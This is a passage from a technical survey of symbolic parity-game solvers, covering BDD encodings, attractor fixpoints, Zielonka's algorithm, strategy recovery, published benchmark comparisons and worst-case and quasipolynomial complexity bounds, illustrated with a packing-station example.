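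| Priority 1 | v1, v2, v3, v5 | (¬*a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*)) ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ *c*) |
| Priority 2 | v0 | ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ ¬*c* |
| Priority 3 | v4 | *a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ ¬*c* |

The BDD for Even's states tests *a* first. If *a* is 1, it ends in the leaf 0, and otherwise it tests *c*. It never tests *b*, because the value of *b* doesn't affect whether a state is in the set.

The transition relation, *E*, represents the moves as a function of six bits, with *a*, *b*, *c* for the current state and *a*′, *b*′, *c*′ for the next one. It is true for ten combinations, one per move. For example, the move from v1 to v5 contributes the term ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ *c* ∧ *a*′ ∧ ¬*b*′ ∧ *c*′. The two moves from v0 lead to 000 and 001, so one term without *c*′ covers both.

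The variable order matters here too. Suppose a larger system has a move that leaves ten bits unchanged. The relation must then include the condition that each of these bits equals its next value. The BDD for this condition has 32 nodes if the order is interleaved, with each bit directly before its next value. It has 3,071 if all ten current bits come first, because the diagram again needs a separate branch for each combination of their values. Lijzenga and van Dijk (2020), in *Symbolic Parity Game Solvers that Yield Winning Strategies*, put the current bits first for simplicity and recommend trying the interleaved order next.

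Numbering the states in binary, as we did, is also naive. Sanchez and colleagues explain that BDDs for relations tend to stay small if neighbouring states differ in only a few bits. Arbitrary numbering doesn't ensure this. For example, forcing the jammed lane moves the station from 011 to 100, which flips every bit. This hardly matters with six states, but in a large model the bits should come from the variables in the system's description.

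### Attractors as fixpoints

Let Pre(*U*) be the set of states with at least one move into *U*. A program computes it in three operations:

1. It renames the bits in the BDD for *U* from *a*, *b*, *c* to *a*′, *b*′, *c*′.
2. It combines the result with *E* by "and", which leaves only the moves that end in *U*.
3. It removes the next-state bits by existential quantification. To remove *a*′, it sets *a*′ to 0 in one copy and to 1 in another, and joins the copies by "or". It does the same for *b*′ and *c*′.

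One computation of Pre is a symbolic step. *Improved Set-based Symbolic Algorithms for Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) counts these steps separately from unions and intersections, which typically take less computation because they involve only the current bits. When Lijzenga and van Dijk profiled their solvers, predecessor computations took 90 to 99% of the time.

From Pre we get the states from which player *P* can force the play into *U* in one move, whatever the opponent *Q* does:

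CPre(*P*, *U*) = (*V*_P ∩ Pre(*U*)) ∪ (*V*_Q \ Pre(*V* \ *U*)).

Here *V*_P and *V*_Q are the two players' states. A state of *P* must have some move into *U*, and a state of *Q* must have no move out of *U*. We have to exclude the unused codes because of the second condition. The code 110 has no moves, so it has none out of *U*, and if *V*_Q included it, every attractor of *P* would too. Chatterjee and colleagues use the equivalent form Pre(*U*) \ (*V*_Q ∩ Pre(*V* \ *U*)), which excludes codes without moves automatically.

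*P*'s attractor to *U* is then the least fixpoint

μ*Z*. (*U* ∪ CPre(*P*, *Z*)),

which a program computes by starting with *U* and adding CPre(*P*, *Z*) until nothing changes. Inside a subgame with state set *S*, it keeps only states in *S* and replaces Pre(*V* \ *Z*) by Pre(*S* \ *Z*). Otherwise a move to a state that the algorithm has already removed would still count as an escape. In the station with the power cut, v3 joined Odd's attractor because the move to the removed state v4 no longer existed. With *V* in place of *S*, the program would miss v3.

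In the subgame without v4, *S* is ¬*a* ∨ (¬*b* ∧ *c*). The first round of computing Even's attractor to the idle state v0 goes as follows.

| Set | Members | Function |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* at the start | v0 | ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ ¬*c* |
| Pre(*Z*) | v0, v2, v5 | (¬*a* ∧ ¬*c*) ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ *c*) |
| Even's states in Pre(*Z*) | none | 0 |
| *S* \ *Z* | v1, v2, v3, v5 | (¬*a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*)) ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ *c*) |
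| Pre(*S* \ *Z*) | v0, v1, v2, v3 | ¬*a* |
| Odd's states in *S* outside Pre(*S* \ *Z*) | v5 | *a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ *c* |
| *Z* after the round | v0, v5 | ¬*b* ∧ (*a* ↔ *c*) |

The first round adds v5, the slow lane, as in the explicit computation. The next three rounds add v1, v3 and v2, and the fifth adds nothing, so the set is stable.

The explicit method with counters handles each move only once. A symbolic program has no counter per state and applies the whole relation again in every round, so on a game this small it does more work. It is the better choice if a few rounds each add millions of states and the diagrams stay small.

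### Zielonka's algorithm with set operations

In the symbolic version, a subgame is a set *S*, and the relation *E* never changes. The set prio[*i*] contains the states of priority *i*.

```
Solve(S):
    if S = ∅:
        return (∅, ∅)

    d ← highest i with S ∩ prio[i] ≠ ∅
    P ← Even if d is even, otherwise Odd
    Q ← the other player
    A ← Attr(P, S ∩ prio[d], S)
    (X_Even, X_Odd) ← Solve(S \ A)
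    B ← Attr(Q, X_Q, S)

    if B = X_Q:
        W_P ← A ∪ X_P
        W_Q ← B
    else:
        (Y_Even, Y_Odd) ← Solve(S \ B)
        W_P ← Y_P
        W_Q ← B ∪ Y_Q

    return (W_Even, W_Odd)

Attr(P, U, S):
    Z ← U
    repeat:
        old ← Z
        Z ← Z ∪ (S ∩ V_P ∩ Pre(Z))
              ∪ ((S ∩ V_Q) \ Pre(S \ old))
    until Z = old
    return Z
```

Every line uses only set operations, comparisons and Pre. The test *B* = *X*_Q comes from the version by Sanchez and colleagues and lets the algorithm skip the second call more often than the previous section's test for an empty set. If *Q*'s attractor adds nothing to *X*_Q, *Q* cannot force the play into *X*_Q from any other state, so *P* wins all the other states by using the first call's strategy in *X*_P and heading for priority *d* in *A*.

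On the packing station, this avoids a call. Odd's attractor to v4 takes one round and adds nothing. Even's attractor to v0 in the remaining subgame takes the five rounds described above and covers all five of its states. In the full game, Even's attractor to these five states also takes one round and adds nothing, so the program returns without solving {v4} separately. The seven rounds take two symbolic steps each, fourteen in total, not counting attractors to the empty set, which are empty.

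A program can also build a restricted copy of the game for each recursive call instead of passing *S* along. The implementation by Sanchez and colleagues does this, which Lijzenga and van Dijk say is why it needs more memory than one of their own solvers.

### Evaluating a nested fixpoint instead

One can also solve the game without recursion or subgames. Hausmann (2024), in *Faster Game Solving by Fixpoint Acceleration*, recalls the result behind this approach: a modal mu-calculus formula with *k* alternating fixpoints defines the winning region of a parity game with *k* priorities. For the packing station, with priorities 1 to 3, Even's winning region is

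μ*X*₃. ν*X*₂. μ*X*₁. CPre(Even, (prio[1] ∩ *X*₁) ∪ (prio[2] ∩ *X*₂) ∪ (prio[3] ∩ *X*₃)).

Each priority has its own fixpoint, as in the earlier formula for a fixed controller, with the highest priority outermost. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) interprets *X*ᵢ as the set of states from which we currently assume that Even wins if the play arrives there with *i* as the highest priority on the way. We start pessimistically with no states for odd *i*, and optimistically with all states for even *i*.

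Direct evaluation works from the inside out. With *X*₃ empty and *X*₂ equal to *V*, the set *X*₁ grows from the empty set to {v5}, then {v1, v5}, then {v0, v1, v3, v5}, and then to all states except v4. A fifth evaluation confirms this set. *X*₂ therefore shrinks to these five states, and because an outer set has changed, *X*₁ starts again from the empty set. Five more evaluations give the same result, so *X*₂ is stable. *X*₃ then grows from the empty set to the same five states, and both inner sets start again, which takes another ten evaluations. These ten cannot change the result, because the formula only uses *X*₃ for states of priority 3, and *X*₃ does not contain v4.

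In total, there are twenty evaluations of two symbolic steps each, so direct evaluation takes forty steps, while Zielonka's algorithm takes fourteen. Some restarts are unnecessary, because when *X*₃ grows, the new *X*₁ cannot be smaller than the old one. *X*₁ can therefore keep its value, and only *X*₂ has to start again. Sanchez and colleagues include this improvement, which would reduce the number of evaluations here to sixteen. In general, it roughly halves the number of priorities in the exponent of the running time. Without it, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, direct evaluation takes on the order of *n*ᶜ symbolic steps for *n* states and *c* priorities, but stores only about *c* sets.

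The station is too small to show which method is faster. In the experiments by Sanchez and colleagues, the fixpoint method was often faster as long as the BDDs stayed small, but its performance dropped more than that of Zielonka's algorithm when the BDDs compressed poorly. Hausmann speeds up the fixpoint method for games with cycle-free parts by crossing each such part in one operation, so the fixpoints range only over the remaining states.

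The same formula can handle a specification automaton without encoding its state in the bits. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) represents the solution as one set of winning positions for each state of the automaton.

### Integer variables and split transition relations

Many models have variables with more than two values, such as the length of a queue. In *Generating and Solving Symbolic Parity Games*, Kant and van de Pol (2014) represent each state as a list of integers and store sets of states as multi-valued decision diagrams, whose nodes test an integer variable and have one branch for each value that occurs. They added this to the model-checking toolset LTSmin, together with a symbolic version of Zielonka's algorithm. On a board game, the model checker NuSMV used less memory than their tool. Kant and van de Pol attribute this to NuSMV using two bits per square, where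 their tool used a 32-bit integer.

The transition relation is often the larger problem. Kant and van de Pol split it into groups *E*₁, …, *E*ₘ, typically one for each kind of action in the model, without ever joining them into a single diagram. A dependency matrix records which variables each group reads or changes. In their tic-tac-toe example, nine variables hold the board and one holds the player whose turn it is. Placing a piece on square 2 involves only that square, the turn, and a marker for the part of the formula under evaluation, so the group for this move stores old and new values for only those variables. Once the program has computed the move for one combination of their values, it can reuse the result for every other position with the same combination.

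This can save a lot. For example, ten packing stations, of which one moves at a time, together have about 60 million states and a billion moves. Each station's group involves one variable and contains ten pairs of old and new values, so a hundred pairs describe the whole relation.

Splitting the moves into groups doesn't affect the algorithm, because a state has a move into *U* if and only if it has one in some group. Pre(*U*) is therefore the union of the results for the separate groups, and CPre needs nothing else. If all stations moved at once, each joint move would have to satisfy a condition for every station, so the relation would be an "and" of parts. Existential quantification doesn't distribute over "and", so the program couldn't simply process the parts one after the other.

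Before solving, the program usually has to find the reachable states by applying the relation repeatedly from the initial state. Laveaux, Wesselink and Willemse (2022), in *On-The-Fly Solving for Symbolic Parity Games*, note that this exploration often takes longer than solving, and show how to stop it early. Some states in a partly explored game may still have undiscovered moves, which can only help the player who owns the state. A win for Even is therefore final if Odd cannot force the play to one of Odd's own unfinished states. To find such wins, the program removes Odd's attractor to these states and solves the rest.

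Suppose the program has explored v0, v1 and v5, and has found v2, the fast lane, but not yet explored it. Odd cannot force the play to v2, because Even can take the slow lane at v1. Even wins from v0, v1 and v5 without entering v2, so the program can determine who wins from the initial state before it explores any state with a jam or a broken station.

### Recovering the strategy

Most early symbolic solvers returned winning regions but not strategies. Lijzenga and van Dijk list several of these solvers, including the four algorithms that Sanchez and colleagues implemented. The LTSmin code by Kant and van de Pol appears able to produce strategies, but their paper focuses on generating games and doesn't report this ability.

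The winning regions are enough for a yes-or-no answer, but a strategy also depends on the order in which states joined the attractor. That order is why Even should take the slow lane at v1. An explicit solver can write the right successor into an array when v1 joins. A symbolic solver has no array with an entry per state, and it loses the order if it keeps only the final set.

The program can save this information as a set of moves, which is another BDD over the current and next bits. When an attractor round adds states to *Z*, the program keeps the moves from *P*'s new states into the old *Z*. In the station example, it keeps the move from v1 to v5 in the second round and the move from v3 to v1 in the third.

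Finding a strategy is harder with nested fixpoints, because the program repeatedly discards and recomputes the inner sets. Earlier fixpoint algorithms either produced no strategy or needed a second, complicated procedure to find one. Lijzenga and van Dijk made symbolic versions of DFI and FPJ, two newer algorithms that maintain a strategy as they run.

DFI, by van Dijk and Rubbens, starts with the guess that Even wins all states of even priority and Odd wins the rest. It then corrects the guess by looking one move ahead, beginning with the lowest priority. On the station, Even starts with only v0. At priority 1, the states v5, v1, v3 and v2 change to Even, in that order. Whenever the program evaluates a state, it replaces the state's recorded moves with those that lead into the region currently assigned to the state's owner. When v1 changes, Even's region contains v5 but not v2, so the program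 records only the slow lane. It doesn't evaluate v1 again, and the final strategy is the one controller B follows.

A correction at a higher priority can invalidate corrections at lower priorities. With the power cut, DFI finds that Odd wins v0. It then resets v1, v2, v3 and v5 to their initial guess because Even's win from them depended on v0. DFI freezes v6, the switched-off state, which Odd already wins. It doesn't evaluate frozen states again until priority 2 is stable, which preserves the moves it has recorded for Odd. The symbolic version stores one set of frozen states per priority.

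FPJ, by Lapauw and colleagues, keeps a justification graph instead. For each state whose winner it has justified, the graph contains the good moves if the winner owns the state, and all moves if the loser does. When a state's winner changes, the program follows the graph backwards, removes every justification that depended on that state, and reevaluates the states whose justifications it removed. At the end, the winner's moves in the graph are the strategy. FPJ needs the graph to run, so it can't save time by leaving out the strategy, as DFI can.

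Both symbolic versions may keep several good moves for one state, whereas an explicit solver would pick one. Lijzenga and van Dijk see this as an advantage for synthesis, since a later step can choose the moves that give the simplest controller.

For verification, the more useful output is often a counterexample, a small part of the system that shows why the specification fails. One way to get it is to add information about individual transitions to the game, but this can make the game far larger. Stramaglia, Keiren and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evidence Generation for Modal μ-Calculus Model Checking (extended version)*, give a toy model in which a single state gains 1,998 dependencies for one action. Their method, implemented in the mCRL2 verification toolset, first solves the game symbolically without this information, using a symbolic Zielonka solver that they extended to also return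 a set of moves sufficient to justify the answer. The set may contain more moves than necessary, which allows a compact representation. An explicit solver then adds the transition information only where these moves require it, and extracts a minimal counterexample, or a minimal witness if the specification holds.

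## How do symbolic parity-game solvers perform on benchmarks?

One symbolic solver solved a game with 26 billion states in under five hours. Another took almost an hour to solve twenty random games of 4,000 states each. An explicit solver, which stores every state separately, solved the same twenty games in about a second. Symbolic solvers store sets of states as decision diagrams, which compress regular sets well and random sets badly, so their performance depends heavily on the benchmark.

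Five comparisons published between 2014 and 2022 used very different games and limits. *Solving Parity Games* (Di Stasio, Murano and Vardi, 2018) compared four symbolic solvers with explicit versions of the same algorithms. The other four comparisons come from papers introduced in the previous section.

| Comparison | Games | Largest game solved | Limits | Times reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant and van de Pol | Connect Four; control software from CERN | 46 billion states | 24 hours, 20 GB | building and solving |
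| Sanchez and colleagues | random games; 14 model-checking problems | 90 bits per state | 12,000 s per batch of 20 random games; 15 GB | solving |
| Di Stasio and colleagues | random and artificial games; two protocols and a truck lift | 20 million states | 200 s | solving |
| Lijzenga and van Dijk | 119 games from the 2020 synthesis competition | 31,717 states | none given | solving |
| Laveaux and colleagues | 14 model-checking and equivalence-checking problems | 474 million states | 1,200 s | building and solving |

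### Random games and regular games

In the twenty games of 4,000 states from Sanchez and colleagues, each state had one or two successors and a random priority, with as many possible priorities as states. On denser random games, the symbolic solvers ran out of memory at 2,000 states, while explicit Zielonka solved twenty such games of 4,000 states in five seconds. A random graph has few identical parts for a decision diagram to share, so the diagram can be larger than a plain list of moves.

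Di Stasio and colleagues compared symbolic and explicit solvers on random games that allowed a move between two states only if their numbers differed by at most 25. The explicit solvers were faster at every size, although earlier work on automata had found that symbolic algorithms do best on graphs of this kind. With 100,000 states and two priorities, Zielonka's algorithm took 19 seconds symbolically and 0.09 seconds explicitly.

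Artificial games with a regular pattern gave the opposite result. In a ladder game, the players own alternate states, and each state has moves to the next two. With 20 million states, explicit Zielonka took 6.3 seconds and symbolic Zielonka took 0.00015 seconds, which is far too short to list the states. Each player can win by moving only between their own states, so every attractor is complete after one round. The sets involved are the even-numbered and the odd-numbered states, and a single bit distinguishes them.

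Clique games, where every state has a move to every other state, have as many priorities as states. Symbolic Zielonka was still faster than the explicit solver, taking 0.037 seconds instead of 0.35 for 8,000 states. An explicit solver must handle 64 million moves in a game of this size, whereas a symbolic solver can represent them all with the condition that the two states differ. A large number of priorities therefore doesn't rule out symbolic solving if the game is regular enough.

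### Verification problems

Games from real verification problems usually have some regularity and few priorities, often at most three. Di Stasio and colleagues tested two communication protocols against the same three properties. The table gives the times for Zielonka's algorithm on the larger versions, which all have three priorities.

| Protocol and property | States | Symbolic | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
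| Sliding window: no deadlock | 2,589,056 | 0.0002 s | 1.02 s |
| Sliding window: a certain message arrives infinitely often | 3,487,731 | over 200 s | 1.81 s |
| Sliding window: infinitely many reads imply infinitely many writes | 6,823,296 | 0.3 s | 3.87 s |
| One-bit: no deadlock | 289,297 | 0.0001 s | 0.13 s |
| One-bit: a certain message arrives infinitely often | 308,737 | 0.0088 s | 0.14 s |
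| One-bit: infinitely many reads imply infinitely many writes | 607,753 | 43.7 s | 0.29 s |

The symbolic solver failed on the message property for one protocol and was slow on the read-write property for the other, so neither the number of states nor the property predicts its performance. The explicit solver's times grow steadily with the number of states and never exceed four seconds.

The encoding may explain some of these results. Di Stasio and colleagues used just enough bits to number the states, which keeps little of the original model's structure. Standard benchmark files have the same drawback. In *Parity Game Solving*, van Dijk (2018) evaluated Oink, his collection of explicit solvers, on 420 random games and on 313 model-checking and 216 equivalence-checking games collected by Jeroen Keiren. Keiren's files list the states and moves one by one, so a symbolic solver that reads them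 cannot recover the original model's variables.

Sanchez and colleagues avoided this by building the diagrams directly from the variables in the original specifications of 14 of these problems. They could use only models whose data could be expressed in Boolean variables. All four of their symbolic solvers finished every problem, using less than 500 megabytes of memory. The explicit solvers ran out of memory on four problems and needed 8 gigabytes or more for the larger ones they did solve.

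Symbolic Zielonka scaled better than explicit Zielonka on the one-bit protocol. With the model's size parameter set to 2, 8 and 32, the symbolic version took 0.6, 3.3 and 10.9 seconds to check that the protocol sends and receives infinitely often. The explicit version took 0.1 seconds at size 2 and 24 seconds at size 8, then ran out of memory at size 32. Explicit Zielonka was faster on one of the three dining philosophers problems, taking 3.4 seconds compared with 7.6 for the symbolic version.

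This comparison even favours the explicit solvers. They received only the states reachable from the initial one, and their times exclude the often considerable work of finding those states. The symbolic solvers worked on all combinations of up to 90 bits, hence the paper's figure of 2⁹⁰ states, though a real system may reach only a tiny fraction of them.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

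Besides Zielonka's algorithm and the fixpoint method, Sanchez and colleagues tested priority promotion and APT. Priority promotion, which Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero introduced in 2016, uses attractors like Zielonka's algorithm but does not solve subgames completely. It works down from the highest priority, computes the attractor for the player whom each priority favours, and sets that region aside. If the opponent can leave a region only for regions set aside earlier, the algorithm raises ("promotes") the region's priority to the lowest among those the opponent can reach, merging the two regions. It then resets the regions below and continues. If the opponent cannot leave a region, the favoured player wins there, and the algorithm removes the region together with its attractor and starts again on the rest of the game.

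APT comes from Kupferman and Vardi's test for whether an automaton accepts any input. APT gradually sorts the states into those a player should try to visit and those the player should avoid.

On the 14 verification problems, the total times were 34.5 seconds for Zielonka's algorithm, 35.5 for priority promotion, 22.6 for the fixpoint method and 23.8 for APT. The fixpoint method and APT did much worse on random games with many priorities, exceeding the time limit at only 250 states. On twenty random games with three priorities and about 2,200 states, all four symbolic solvers took between 2,900 and 4,300 seconds, while the explicit solvers took 17 seconds. Sanchez and colleagues suggest using Zielonka's algorithm or priority promotion in practice, because nobody can tell in advance whether the decision diagrams will stay small.

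The results for APT are inconsistent. An earlier study by Di Stasio, Murano, Perelli and Vardi found explicit APT much faster than Zielonka's algorithm when the number of states is exponential in the number of priorities. Sanchez and colleagues repeated that experiment symbolically and found no clear advantage. On their own problems, APT was faster than Zielonka's algorithm in all six deadlock checks. But in the 2018 comparison by Di Stasio and colleagues, symbolic APT took more than 200 seconds on the sliding-window deadlock check that symbolic Zielonka finished in 0.0002 seconds. The implementations and encodings differ, so these results are weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

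The small progress measures algorithm gives each state a tuple of counters and raises the counters until they are consistent. Di Stasio and colleagues tried two symbolic versions of it, and both did badly. On the random games with two priorities, neither version solved games with 7,000 states within 200 seconds, while symbolic Zielonka took less than one second. A symbolic version of small progress measures has to split the states by counter value, which can break large regular sets into many small ones.

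### Building the game and solving it

A program must construct the game from a model and a formula before a solver can run, so the solver's running time is only part of the total time. Kant and van de Pol timed the two stages separately when checking whether the player Yellow can force a win in Connect Four.

| Board | States | Building | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4 | 13 million | 7 s | 37 s |
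| 6 × 4 | 380 million | 13 s | 565 s |
| 6 × 5 | 26 billion | 574 s | 17,139 s |
| 7 × 5 | 1.6 trillion | 1,122 s | out of memory |
| 6 × 6 | 1.6 trillion | 10,750 s | out of memory |
| 7 × 6 (standard) | 200 trillion | 81,116 s | out of memory |

The explicit solver solved only the smallest board, in 118 seconds. The model checker NuSMV took 74 seconds for that board and 2,657 seconds for the next one, and did not finish the 6 × 5 board within 24 hours.

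The state count is a poor measure of difficulty. The 7 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards both have 1.6 trillion states, but the diagram for the reachable states has 3.3 million nodes on the 7 × 5 board and 22 million on the 6 × 6 board, and building the 6 × 6 game took almost ten times as long.

For the CERN software, which controls part of a particle detector through a hierarchy of state machines, building the game usually took longer than solving it. The deadlock check needed 190 seconds for building and 47 for solving. A second property needed 1,142 seconds for building and 172 for solving. Solving took longer only for the progress property, at 2,471 seconds compared with 1,266 for building. For a fourth property, responsiveness, the tool could not build the game within 24 hours.

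These times depend heavily on how the program divides the moves into groups. For the deadlock check, Kant and van de Pol also tried groups that followed the parts of the formula instead of the actions in the model. Building the game then took 16,856 seconds, although it had only a third as many states. On the 6 × 5 Connect Four board, the same grouping produced the largest game the tool solved, with 46 billion states instead of 26 billion. It also more than doubled the total time, to 38,646 seconds.

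Building the game dominated the running time even more clearly in the experiments by Laveaux and colleagues, whose problems include security and communication protocols, a train interlocking system and a workload manager used at CERN. Their tool fully explored 11 of the 14 games within 1,200 seconds, and for all 11, exploration took longer than solving. The largest of these games had 474 million states and took 286 seconds to explore and less than a second to solve. More efficient attractor computation in the newer solver may partly explain the contrast with Connect Four. The 2014 solver always applied the groups of moves in a fixed order, without the ordering techniques that tools use for exploration.

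### Solving during exploration

If exploration takes most of the time, stopping it early can help more than a faster solver. As the previous section explained, a program can safely determine some winners in an unfinished game. But running a complete solver again and again is expensive, so Laveaux and colleagues also used partial solvers, which look only for winning regions of a simple shape. They tested three kinds:

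- A search for solitaire cycles finds states from which a player can stay forever among their own states, all with priorities that favour that player. The broken state v4 of the packing station, with its loop of priority 3, is an example for Odd.
- A search for forced cycles also allows states of the opponent, as long as the player can keep the play among favourable priorities whatever the opponent does.
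- A search for fatal attractors finds states of one favourable priority from which the player can force a return to such states without meeting a higher priority on the way.

Only the fatal-attractor search can find that Even wins from v0, where the station is idle. Even can always force the play back to v0, but the route may pass through states of priority 1, and the two cycle searches do not allow those states for Even.

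The tool alternated between exploring and solving, with a target of about a tenth of its time for solving. For the sliding-window protocol, a complete exploration reached 13 billion states before timing out at 1,200 seconds. With the search for solitaire cycles, the tool found a forbidden error after 400,000 states and 1.5 seconds. In a security protocol, it found a deadlock in 0.2 seconds instead of 979.

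Simple searches are not always enough. Another property of the sliding-window protocol requires that any action enabled infinitely often also happens infinitely often. Both searches for cycles timed out on it. The search for fatal attractors and a complete Zielonka solver restricted to the safe part of the game each refuted it after about 7,000 states, in roughly a second.

Early stopping mostly helped to find violations. In ten of the eleven problems where some partial solver stopped before exploring everything, the property was false. The exception was the property that a job *can* become alive again infinitely often, which a single run can establish. The three problems that required complete exploration all had true properties, including the absence of leaked secrets in a protocol. A solver generally has to cover every reachable state to prove that nothing bad can happen, while one bad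 run is enough to refute it. In these three problems, the repeated attempts to solve the game early only added to the running time. Laveaux and colleagues put this overhead at about 30 percent on average.

### Synthesis tools and the current standing

Games from reactive synthesis are much smaller. The 119 games that Lijzenga and van Dijk took from the 2020 edition of SYNTCOMP, the annual synthesis competition, had three to eight priorities, and the family with the largest games averaged only 2,650 states per game. Symbolic Zielonka took 34 seconds for all the games together, and FPJ took 42. DFI took 48 seconds, or 71 when it also recorded strategies.

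Fifteen games about arbiters, which grant access to a shared resource, account for more than half of each solver's total time. Zielonka's algorithm was fastest on those games, and DFI without strategies was fastest on each of the other six families. DFI also needed fewer diagram nodes than Zielonka's algorithm in every family, even when it recorded strategies.

Lijzenga and van Dijk did not include explicit solvers because the running times were already too short for a meaningful comparison. They also started from explicit games and excluded the conversion to decision diagrams from their running times, so their results don't show that a synthesis tool would gain anything by switching to decision diagrams. To benefit, the tool would probably have to build the automaton and the game symbolically from the start.

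Strix, which won the competition in 2018 and 2019, translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton and turns the automaton into a parity game. *SemML* (2025) presents a tool that takes the same general approach. The tool ended Strix's long lead by winning the tracks for deciding whether any controller can satisfy a given LTL formula. It attaches logical information from the translation to the game's states and combines this information with machine learning. According to *SemML*, the tool solved more of the competition's problems than Strix and was significantly faster on the larger ones. The competition ran again in 2026, and its results were on the programme of SYNT 2026, a workshop on synthesis.

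Symbolic Zielonka remains in use for verification, for example in the 2025 method for generating counterexamples in mCRL2.

A newer approach to synthesis uses a language model to search for a controller. In a paper for the 2026 workshop, Schmitt and colleagues have large reasoning models generate hardware circuits from temporal specifications, and give the models feedback from formal verification tools until a circuit provably meets its specification. The tools only have to check one finished candidate at a time, as they do with a trained controller.

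## How long can solving take in the worst case, and what did the polynomial-time algorithm of 2026 change?

Each call of Zielonka's algorithm can make two more. On the benchmarks this rarely caused trouble, but on some games the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Counting the recursive calls

Let *C*(*n*, *d*) be the largest number of calls, including the initial one, that the algorithm can make on a game with *n* states and *d* different priorities. The first recursive call receives at least one state fewer and no state of the highest priority. The second also receives fewer states, but may still contain all *d* priorities. Therefore

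*C*(*n*, *d*) ≤ 1 + *C*(*n* − 1, *d* − 1) + *C*(*n* − 1, *d*),

and an empty game takes one call. If we add 1 to both sides, *C* + 1 follows the rule of Pascal's triangle, which gives

*C*(*n*, *d*) ≤ 2 · (C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)) − 1,

where C(*n*, *i*), with an upright C, is the number of ways to choose *i* of *n* states. For a fixed number of priorities the bound grows like *n*ᵈ. If every state has its own priority, it is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For the packing station, with six states and three priorities, the formula allows 83 calls, and the algorithm made five.

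In 2011, Friedmann constructed a family of games whose size grows linearly while the number of calls grows exponentially. A simpler game, a chain of *k* pairs of states *x*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ, shows how this can happen.

- *x*ᵢ has priority *i* + 2 and a single move, to *w*ᵢ.
- *w*ᵢ has a move to itself and, unless it is the last, a move to *x*ᵢ₊₁. If *i* is odd, Odd owns *w*ᵢ and its priority is 2. If *i* is even, Even owns it and its priority is 1.

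A player who stays in one of their own *w* states forever therefore loses. The owner of the last one, *w*ₖ, can only stay there, and so loses to the opponent. The opponent also owns *w*ₖ₋₁ and can move up to *w*ₖ from there, and so wins from every state in the chain.

A person can see this at once, but the algorithm needs two recursive calls to establish it. The highest priority is at *x*ₖ and favours the owner of *w*ₖ. That player's attractor to *x*ₖ contains only *x*ₖ, because the owner of *w*ₖ₋₁ can stay at *w*ₖ₋₁. The first call then receives a chain of *k* − 1 pairs and *w*ₖ, which is cut off from it. The opponent wins *w*ₖ, but the owner of *w*ₖ wins the whole shorter chain, because that chain ends in a state that belongs to the opponent. The algorithm then computes the opponent's attractor to *w*ₖ, which adds *x*ₖ, *w*ₖ₋₁ and *x*ₖ₋₁ and stops before *w*ₖ₋₂, because the owner of *w*ₖ₋₂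 can stay there. The second call receives the remaining *k* − 2 pairs, which the algorithm has already solved as part of the shorter chain.

The states that earlier calls have cut off do not affect this argument. Solving a chain of *k* pairs therefore takes at least one more call than solving the chains of *k* − 1 and *k* − 2 pairs combined. The number of calls grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.6 per pair. For 50 pairs, or 100 states, it is at least 66 billion.

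Many solvers first split a game into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach each other. This makes the chain easy to solve, because each of its components is a single state, but it doesn't help with a game that forms one large component.

### Quasipolynomial algorithms

Whichever player wins from a given state, Even or Odd, has a positional strategy that proves it, and a program can check that proof in polynomial time. Deciding the winner is therefore in both NP and coNP. Few natural problems in both classes have gone long without a polynomial-time algorithm, so parity games looked easier than the typical exponential problem. Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time.

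In 2017, Calude, Jain, Khoussainov, Li and Stephan found the first quasipolynomial algorithm, which runs in time *n* to a power that grows only logarithmically. It searches a play for a long list of moments such that the highest priority between each moment and the next is even. If the list has more moments than the game has states, some state occurs twice in it, so the play has gone round a cycle that favours Even.

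A record with about log₂ *n* entries can replace the list, which would take too much space to store. The record works like a binary counter. Entry *i* represents a list of 2ⁱ moments, and two lists of equal length can merge into one of twice the length. Each entry is empty or holds one priority, so there are only about (*d* + 1) to the power log₂ *n* possible records. Pairing every state with every record turns the parity game into a larger but much simpler game, in which Even only has to reach a record that represents a long enough list.

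Parys showed in 2019 that a change to Zielonka's algorithm also gives a quasipolynomial bound. Lehtinen, Schewe and Wojtczak then improved his version, and Lehtinen and colleagues present both versions. The change concerns the search for dominions, which are sets of states in which one player can win without ever leaving the set. Two disjoint dominions cannot both contain more than half of the states, so the algorithm can restrict most of its searches to small ones.

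Each call has two size limits, *p*_E for Even's dominions and *p*_O for Odd's. If the highest priority *d* is even, the call returns a region that contains every dominion of Even with at most *p*_E states, and that avoids every dominion of Odd with at most *p*_O states. It works in three steps:

1. Call the same procedure with *p*_O halved, and keep only the region it returns.
2. In that region, set aside Even's attractor to the states of priority *d*. Solve the rest with both limits unchanged, and remove Odd's attractor to whatever Odd wins there.
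3. Call the same procedure on what is left, again with *p*_O halved.

Two half-size searches and one full search are enough to remove any dominion *D* of Odd with at most *p*_O states. Suppose that step 1 leaves some of *D*. By the argument used in the correctness proof of the original algorithm, Odd can win in part of the remainder without visiting priority *d*. This part, together with the states of *D* from which Odd can force the play into smaller dominions, is also a dominion of Odd. This second dominion must have more than *p*_O/2 states, or step 1 would have removed all of it. Step 2 removes whatever step 1 left of it, so at most *p*_O/2 states of *D* remain, and step 3 removes those.

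Only step 2 keeps both limits, and it has one priority fewer. With ℓ = ⌊log₂ *p*_E⌋ + ⌊log₂ *p*_O⌋, the number of calls satisfies

*R*(*d*, ℓ) ≤ 1 + 2*R*(*d*, ℓ − 1) + *R*(*d* − 1, ℓ),

and Lehtinen and colleagues derive the bound 2^(ℓ+1) · C(*d* + ℓ, ℓ) − 1. To solve the whole game, both limits start at *n*, so ℓ is at most 2 log₂ *n*. The total running time is *n* to a power of order log(1 + *d*/log *n*), which is polynomial if the number of priorities grows no faster than log *n*.

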